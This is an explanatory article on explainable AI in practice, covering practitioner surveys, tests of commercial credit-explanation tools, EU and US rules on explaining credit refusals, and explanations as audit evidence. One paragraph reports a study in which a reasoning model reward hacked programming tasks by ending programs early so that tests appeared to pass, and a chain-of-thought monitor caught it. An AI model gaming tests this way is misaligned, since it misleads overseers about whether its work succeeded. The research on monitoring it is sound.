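For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 30 people from some 20 companies and non-profit organisations. Engineers and data scientists were the most common readers of explanations, which they used to check before release whether a model relied on sensible features. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five were by engineers and one each by loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of these explanations was for the person affected by the decision.

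The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with the organisation's own experts, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious signal. An engineer can use that information, but a company may not want to show it to a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some counterfactuals were implausible. Companies also worried that explanations might help outsiders reconstruct private training data. Most organisations judged whether an explanation was correct by their experts' judgment, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness.

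Explanation software has since become routine in some industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% applied some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood it, mostly because they had bought models from other companies. The survey did not measure how many people read the explanations, and the most common type of model reported was gradient-boosted trees rather than neural networks. A newer round closed on 31 July 2026, and Burges Salmon expected the results by the end of the year (*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

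*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of practitioners and finds that since 2023 they have made explanation toolkits part of their daily work. Many also adapt SHAP and LIME output to show the features most relevant to a particular reader. This probably makes the explanations easier to use, but someone at the company then chooses what to leave out.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from industry and universities who worked with language software. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's output to clients or users. Eleven said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals.

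Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got a more favourable answer from 34 users of post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. But 15 said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. Developers and researchers were still the most common intended audience, named by 21 respondents, while ten named non-experts.

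### Seven companies' tools on the same credit models

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested commercial explanation tools on models the tools had not been designed for (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). They gave seven companies the same credit-card models, trained on real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a large neural network with hundreds of features, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

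To study refusals, the researchers selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default under the XGBoost model was above 10%. The task was to name the four features that did most to cause each refusal. Five of the seven companies did this task, and the researchers also ran four versions of SHAP and LIME on it themselves.

Nobody knew the correct four features, so the researchers used two indirect tests:

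1. Find another applicant who is as similar as possible on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse this neighbour too.
2. Change the four features in the applicant's favour and measure how far the predicted risk falls. It should fall further than when four random features change.

The table gives the average results for SHAP tools that ranked features by how much they raised the predicted risk, for LIME tools, and for features chosen at random. "Complex" refers to the models with many features.

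| Features chosen by | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: applicants approved after the change | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by increase in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models. It did much better on the logistic regression and beat SHAP in the second test, probably because its linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model.

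Some of the difference may come from how the tools ranked features. Suppose an applicant's card balance adds 3 points to her predicted risk, her short credit history adds 2, and her record of paying the mortgage on time subtracts 6. A tool that ranks features by size, ignoring sign, would give the mortgage record as the main reason for refusing her. Two of the six SHAP tools ranked features this way, and the published averages imply that on complex models about a fifth of their neighbours were accepted, compared with 4% for the other four. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the table is not a clean comparison of SHAP with LIME.

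A feature the model never uses could pass the first test if it correlates closely with features the model does use, since applicants who match on one would tend to match on the others. The second test is a better check of whether the model uses a feature. On the complex models, changing the features named by the better SHAP tools lowered the predicted risk more than changing those features' closest correlates did. But the average fall was only about 4 percentage points, and most applicants would still have been refused.

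### How far the tools agreed

When two of the better SHAP tools were given the same applicant and the same complex model, an average of 1.8 of the four features each listed were the same. For two LIME tools, the average was only 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for the SHAP tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools. An applicant could therefore get substantially different reasons for the same refusal depending on which product the lender had bought.

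FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) attributes much of this disagreement to correlated features. For example, one tool may identify payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues sorted the features into 14 categories, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. But agreement between the LIME tools rose even more, from 0.3 to 1.5, although the features they identified had done little better than random ones. Broad categories make it easier for any two tools to agree, so agreement at that level is weak evidence that either tool is right.

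The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. The reasons overlapped most, at 30%, when the better SHAP tools were used on the two complex models. The models may rely on different features, so the difference isn't necessarily an error.

The companies' second task was to find changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, the changes they proposed were often not enough for approval unless the researchers allowed many changes or implausibly large ones. Explanations also had limited use in reducing racial disparities. Removing or adjusting the features that contributed most to a disparity made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer, while automated searches through many alternative models found fairer ones with less loss of accuracy.

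Later evidence on whether to use SHAP or LIME is mixed. The two performed almost identically in Katakam's test on credit-card records, but that test retrained the model. FinRegLab's tests kept the model fixed, so their results are closer to what a refused applicant needs to know.

### Three faults that explanations exposed

The best-known fault discovered by using an explanation was in a horse classifier. In 2016, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two image classifiers on a public collection of photographs that researchers had used since 2007. The two recognised horses about equally well, but the heatmaps highlighted the horse for one, a deep neural network, and a line of text in the corner for the other, an older type of classifier. The text was the source tag of a photographer's archive and appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

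The researchers confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer labelled it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse. Accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because the test pictures carried the same tag.

In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could predict pneumonia well by recognising which system an X-ray came from. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it did so almost perfectly. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

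These heatmaps showed that the marks were informative, but they did not show that the pneumonia network used them. The evidence on that network came from a third hospital system, where its AUC was 0.82, down from 0.93. Knowing which of the first two systems an X-ray came from would have given an AUC of 0.86 on their combined test set.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee directly tested whether marks on X-rays affected networks that detected COVID-19. Their heatmaps often highlighted the letters that label the left or right side of an X-ray, and swapping these letters between images changed the networks' outputs.

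In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. One trick was to end the program before all the tests had run, so that it appeared to have passed. The model's chains of thought often described the cheating openly, and another language model, GPT-4o, read them and flagged it. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases of the two most widespread tricks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The early exits were easy to confirm because the submitted code contained the command that ended the program.

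### Explanations in approved medical devices

Regulators have approved some medical AI products that offer little explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) names two, Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, which look for cancer in images of tissue. When Paige Prostate finds a suspicious slide, it marks the single point most likely to show cancer. The pathologist can examine that point but cannot tell from the mark which features of the tissue led the software to choose it.

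In the study behind Paige Prostate's US authorisation in 2021, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software. Their detection of cancer improved by 7.3% on average with it. Every warning the pathologists saw came with a marked point on the image, so the study can't show how much the point contributed.

Doctors disagree about whether such products need explanations. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated performance and reliability on new patients as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explanations only as recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves take a middle position, that explanations matter most for high-stakes decisions and in a product's early years of use.

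A hospital that wants to examine a purchased product itself usually has no access to the product's internals, so it has to alter the images and observe how the output changes. For tissue slides, this can take thousands of runs per slide, and covering part of a slide with a solid colour can distort the result.

### What refused applicants read

To write a refusal notice, lenders translate features into reason codes. Blattner and colleagues could not examine this step in FinRegLab's tests because few of the companies offered the translation as a service and because the credit bureau that supplied the data had required the researchers to hide the names of some features. Good results for a tool in these tests therefore don't establish that the notice is accurate.

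Many lenders prefer general reasons. FinRegLab found that they want to protect their trade secrets and make notices easier to understand. Standard phrases also reduce the lender's legal uncertainty. But some phrases on the official sample list are so general that an applicant can learn little from them. For example, an applicant who reads "Length of employment" is not told what was wrong with it. A notice also usually has room for only about four reasons, even if the model used hundreds of features.

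General reasons can also fail to show how features interact. In FinRegLab's example, late mortgage payments predict default much more strongly when the applicant owes $200,000 than when she owes $50,000. A notice that mentions only late payments leaves out the role of the balance. But a notice that mentions the balance, though accurate, might lead her to pay down the mortgage and miss payments on other debts, which could hurt her chances of approval.

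Some refusals don't depend on the score. For example, a lender may automatically refuse anyone with a recorded bankruptcy, and no explanation of the network would reveal that rule.

### Faults nobody noticed

Case reports can show that explanations sometimes expose faults, but not how often. Suppose researchers have published 50 cases in which an explanation exposed a model's reliance on a spurious signal. Explanations would have caught half of these faults if 100 models had one, but only one in 200 if 10,000 did, and the published cases can't show which is true. The horse pictures had been public for nine years before anyone reported the tag, and nobody knows how many similar signals remain unnoticed.

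Selection also affects which cases become public. Researchers are more likely to write a paper about a heatmap that showed a model relying on a photographer's tag than about a month spent looking at uninformative heatmaps. Companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products, and some of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed asked to stay anonymous. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer their survey. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

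Faults in the explanations themselves can also go unnoticed. Zia and Malik found that a common fix for garbled right-to-left text in SHAP and LIME plots made Urdu labels even less legible than no fix at all, because it relied on letter shapes missing from the fonts normally used for Urdu. A developer who didn't read Urdu couldn't have told from the plot that the fix had failed.

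## What the law requires an explanation to contain

If applicant B asks why the lender refused her, the explanation it must give depends on where she lives. In the European Union, she can ask how the decision used her personal data. In the United States, she can ask for the main reasons for the refusal but not for an explanation of how the model works.

### When a credit score is already a decision

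The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

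These rights are hard to use when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and said that its customers made the decisions.

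The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to give OQ an explanation, and a bank generally doesn't have the information to provide one.

The ruling gives no figure for how strongly the bank must rely on the score. A lender arguing that its loan officers make the decisions would presumably need records of officers departing from the score.

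### The procedure actually applied

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good and so could not explain the refusal.

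A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

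The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the system used. The company must provide it even if the system is complicated.

An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The right to an explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

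As an alternative, the CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. B could be told, "With savings of 0.5 instead of 0.25, we would have approved you." The CJEU said only that a national court *could* accept such information, though many readers take this as an endorsement of counterfactual explanations. B's sentence also leaves out income, which the network used too, so a careful lender would add a list of the data it had used.

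The word "actually" matters as much as the demand for clarity because it makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of some other procedure would not qualify. If the score CK received differed from the one in her real profile, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a language model's chain of thought would not be a sufficient explanation if it omitted a remark in the prompt that changed the decision.

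Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company which considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A lender may therefore be able to withhold its exact weights from B, but not from the authority or court.

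### Newer European rights

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review. These are all part of a right to human intervention, so a letter generated by software may not be enough on its own. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

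Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The organisation that uses the system, such as a lender, must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

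It is unclear whether B can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published that July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed parts of it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the first three sections of Chapter III apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

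Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so on its wording the right has applied since August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk until December 2027, while B could reply that the Act's annex already lists such systems. The amended article doesn't settle which reading is correct.

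The table compares these rights with the American rule discussed next:

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores that others strongly rely on | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
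| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even with a person involved | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear for credit scoring until 2 December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | In force |

### Specific reasons in the United States

The American duty to explain credit refusals is older than the methods in the earlier sections. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

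The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

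For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The two comparisons use different baselines and can give different reasons, either of which the lender could defend. B has an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.25, and for refused applicants each unit of income is worth 1 point and each unit of savings 2. If people who barely passed average 0.5 on both features, B falls short only on savings, by 0.5 points, so savings is the main reason. If the average for all applicants is 0.8 for income and 0.3 for savings, she falls short by 0.3 points on income and 0.1 on savings, so income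 is the main reason.

The commentary's methods suit a scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. A neural network doesn't assign such points, so the lender has to calculate each factor's contribution with a method such as Shapley values. Because the lender relies on such a tool, the disagreements between tools in FinRegLab's tests become a legal problem.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying its algorithm is complex. The following year it warned lenders not to choose the closest phrase from the official sample list if that phrase doesn't describe the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on a range of subjects in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

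In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending rule can be discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The proposal would leave the duty to give reasons unchanged but make some explanations less useful to applicants, because evidence that a neutral-looking feature mainly disadvantages one group would no longer support a claim under the regulation.

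### Guidance for banks' own checks

Bank regulators also want models to be understandable, but mainly to the bank itself. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance for 15 years on the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. It called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. It also called for critical review by people independent of the developers and competent to challenge them.

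The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 excludes generative AI. The exclusion doesn't affect a scoring network like the lender's, which produces a number, but it would affect a language model that turned the network's attributions into a refusal letter. A bank could therefore validate its scoring model thoroughly under the new guidance and still send B a letter with a reason that the language model had made up. Regulation B would still apply to that letter, because the lender's duty doesn't depend on which software wrote it.

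Canada's federal financial regulator has chosen a broader scope for its Guideline E-23 on model risk, which explicitly covers AI and machine learning. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. Like the American guidance, it concerns how institutions manage their models and doesn't give a refused applicant a right to reasons.

### Legal experts judge sample explanations

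None of these rules prescribes a particular explanation method. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they thought of existing methods. They invented a case in which a bank's automated system decides on credit, and showed the experts several explanations of its decisions, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed the questionnaire properly, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

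The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help a person exercise her rights. The group was small and hand-picked, so the study can't show how common these views are among lawyers.

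The study describes guidance from 2018 that helps explain the experts' complaint about missing information. In it, European data protection authorities recommended telling people which categories of data a system uses and why they are relevant, how the organisation builds any profile, and how it uses that profile to decide. A list of SHAP values shows the features but not why the lender thinks they are relevant or how it built the model.

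### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, translated the Act's provisions into properties of an explanation and tried to rank methods by how well they meet them. For Article 86, they required explanations of individual decisions that name every feature that mattered and no others, stay stable and use few features. For the technical documentation that Article 11 requires from providers, they wanted a detailed description of the whole model.

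They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT made the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. The score for each provision is an average of the ratings for the properties it requires, with less weight on those it requires only in part. The table shows what their ratings and formula give for five of the methods under Article 86, where 1 is the maximum:

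| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on its perfect ratings for faithfulness, which are hard to reconcile with the proofs that SHAP can give a relevant feature a value of 0. If both ratings were 3 instead of 5, its overall score would fall to 0.67, just below that of anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't vary the ratings.

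They state that the scores are not proof of compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. A developer could reasonably use them to shortlist methods. But even a perfect attribution would leave out the AI system's role in the procedure, which Article 86 also requires the explanation to cover. The lender would still have to tell B whether a loan officer had looked at her case and could have overruled the system's score.

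### What it takes to contest a decision

B might accept that the refusal was right and ask what to change, which researchers call recourse, or she might think it was wrong and want it overturned, which they call contestation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanations are of little use for contestation.

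An explanation may reveal something absurd, as people usually hope it will, without showing that the decision itself was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition that this is a mistake is right, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. A counterfactual has the same weakness. It might show that the lender would approve someone almost identical to B. If two such similar people ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's approval. Most models make errors somewhere, so showing that an error exists gives the lender little reason to reverse B's refusal.

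The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason to reverse the decision by its own standards. The simplest is an error in the data. Suppose the lender recorded B's savings as 0.25 when they were 0.5. If B can see the data and query the model with the correct figure, she will get a score of 1.5, which is enough for approval. The lender could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to see the data used about them and query the model a limited number of times.

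Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about B. If the lender trained many such models, the paper's theorem gives a minimum for how often they would misjudge her:

`chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)`

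Suppose 30 of 100 models would approve B and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, all 70 models that refused her are right, including the lender's. The disagreement is better evidence that a person should review the case than that the refusal should be overturned.

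The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student whose work software has flagged as cheating can show drafts and handwritten notes, and B might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The paper proves that, with ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But a real lender has no model for calculating how much the contract should change B's score, so B would have to persuade a person.

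Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this. The right to express a view could cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation could cover queries and disagreement between models. They conclude that the usual explanations are not an adequate effort to comply. Their reading goes further than the CJEU's ruling. The CJEU said that a national court could accept information about how a change in the data would have altered the result, and it didn't discuss rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge the burden on lenders, which would have to train several models, answer applicants' evidence and risk exposing trade secrets.

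Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues require enough to overturn the decision. By Huang and Grote's standard, "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" is powerful evidence. It applies to the person's own case, and nobody needs statistical training to understand it.

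Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, failed personality tests that employers used to screen candidates for low-skilled service jobs. A counterfactual might have shown that better test results would have got him an interview. But he would still have had to show that his illness had affected the results and that it had no bearing on his ability to do the job. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation.

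A company that wants to avoid complaints can report a true counterfactual that serves as advice, such as saving more, and leave out one that exposes discrimination. Huang and Grote would let people rely on any counterfactual in which changing a forbidden feature flips the decision, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have flipped it.

To prevent companies from choosing only convenient answers, they suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Both papers therefore reach much the same remedy, although they disagree about explanations. The limit is hard to set. If the lender returned exact scores, B could work out its formula for refused applicants from three well-chosen points, although a real network would take far more queries. But with too few queries, she could miss discrimination that depends on a combination of features. For example, a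 model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but accepted as a white man. There are 3 ways to change two yes-or-no features and 31 ways to change five, so an applicant with ten queries could test fewer than a third of the 31.

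## Explanations as evidence in audits

People who don't trust a lender must be able to check an auditor's conclusions about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats auditability as separate from explainability, because good documentation and logs can let outsiders examine a system that nobody can explain. Conversely, a lender could send every applicant an explanation and still be unable to tell an auditor which version of its network each explanation describes.

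### Claims that someone can test

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, who include lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, studied what American law requires when a person must explain a decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), they concluded that the explanation must usually show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. Software can often determine this by changing the inputs, without anyone tracing the signals inside the network.

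Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed treating the explanation as a small predictor. If applicant B learns that low savings caused her refusal, the explanation predicts that she would be approved with higher savings. An examiner can test many changes like this and count how often the explanation's prediction matches the network's output. A regulator could then require a match in a stated share of cases. The researchers also wanted system designers to store the data from each decision so that someone could reconstruct and probe it later.

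In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked AI developers to make verifiable claims about their systems, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. They also recommended audit trails, which they compared to an aircraft's flight data recorder, and warned that interpretability research without enough rigour could create unjustified trust.

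These proposals and later ones suggest five requirements for an explanation to count as audit evidence:

- It makes a precise claim. "The network relies on savings" is too vague to test, but "B would have been approved with savings of 0.5" takes one query.
- It comes with a record of the input, the model version and the settings of the explanation method.
- Someone else can use the record to get the same result, or one within a stated margin.
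- It has a known error rate. The anchor "savings of at least 0.65" has one, because 3% of the applicants who meet it are refused. An attribution has none until somebody turns it into a prediction and counts the failures.
- Somebody independent of the audited party produces it or checks it.

An audited party can produce misleading explanations, so an auditor should give little weight to an explanation that nobody else can recompute. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Yet the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance without involving an outside body.

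Recent proposals concentrate on the record. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* recommends that organisations regularly pick one recent case and try to reconstruct it from their files, perhaps within 72 hours. The file should contain four things:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the system in force at the time, including the model identifier, instructions and key settings
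- the inputs that shaped the outcome, and their sources
- the person responsible, the checks made and any later changes

Piernot wrote in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, configuration or thresholds. Several suppliers may each hold part of the missing information, while the company with the legal duty to explain a decision may hold very little of it.

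### One Shapley value in the audit file

Suppose applicant A's income and savings are both 1, and the lender's file on her contains the line "Contribution of income: 0.5". The auditor tests this by setting A's income to 0 and leaving her savings at 1. A's score stays at 2, so the lender appears to have reported a contribution that doesn't exist.

Both results are correct. The network gives these four scores:

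| Features kept at A's values | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Income only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Savings only | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 |

The Shapley value averages what income adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

`φ_income = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.5`

The auditor measured only the second difference, which is 0. This is occlusion, which answers a different question from the Shapley value.

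The file has to state what the number measures and which output it explains. If the lender had explained the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, income would have had a Shapley value of 0 and savings a value of 1, because savings alone are enough for approval. The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline split equally between past applicants at (0, 0) and (1, 1), income's share of the score was 0.25.

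A usable entry might read: "The exact Shapley value of income for input (1, 1) is 0.5 points. It explains the raw score of model version 3.2, with missing features set to 0." Anyone who can query version 3.2 can confirm this with four queries. The entry doesn't support the claim that A needed her income to get the loan, and the auditor's own test shows that she didn't.

If the lender had estimated the value from random orders, the entry would also need the number of orders and the sampling error. In any one order, income adds either 0 or 1 point, so an average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05 points. If the auditor ran another 100 orders, the two estimates would differ by more than 0.14 points only about 5% of the time. A larger gap would be a reason to check whether the lender had used a different model or baseline.

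### What each level of access allows

An auditor can confirm A's Shapley value with queries alone, but other claims require more access. The table applies the categories of Casper and colleagues to the lender's network:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Shapley values, counterfactuals, and whether changing a feature changes a decision |
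| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations | Small shifts that a plain "approved" or "refused" conceals |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the lender's servers, without copying the weights | Gradients, internal features, and behaviour after further training |
| White-box | The same, with a copy of the model | The same claims, without relying on the lender's servers |
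| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Where a spurious signal came from, and what the lender knew about it |

Outside-the-box access supplements other kinds of access, since an auditor can't test the network with documents alone. But documents can save the auditor a lot of searching. For example, an auditor who reads that the training data included branch codes knows to test whether those codes affect the network's decisions.

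Developers worry that auditors could leak a model, and Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors could write their tests using a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one, or they could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules could add penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to report what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether "no problem found" came from a few hundred queries or from a search of the network's internals.

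### Checking explanations from outside

Customers or a campaign group might try to audit a lender by pooling the decisions and explanations people have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg, calculates how many cases they would need. The paper treats each explanation as a simple rule that applies within a region around the person's case. The auditors check the rule by finding other people in that region and counting how many of their decisions the rule predicts incorrectly.

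This works for A's anchor, "savings of at least 0.65", when applicants are spread evenly. The anchor's region contains 35% of them, so a group with 100 other applicants' files would have about 35 cases to check. If the region contained one applicant in a million, the group would probably have none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. With too few cases, any auditing method will misjudge some sets of explanations at least a third of the time.

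The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one constructed example, any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction `3^(1−d)` of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one person in a billion.

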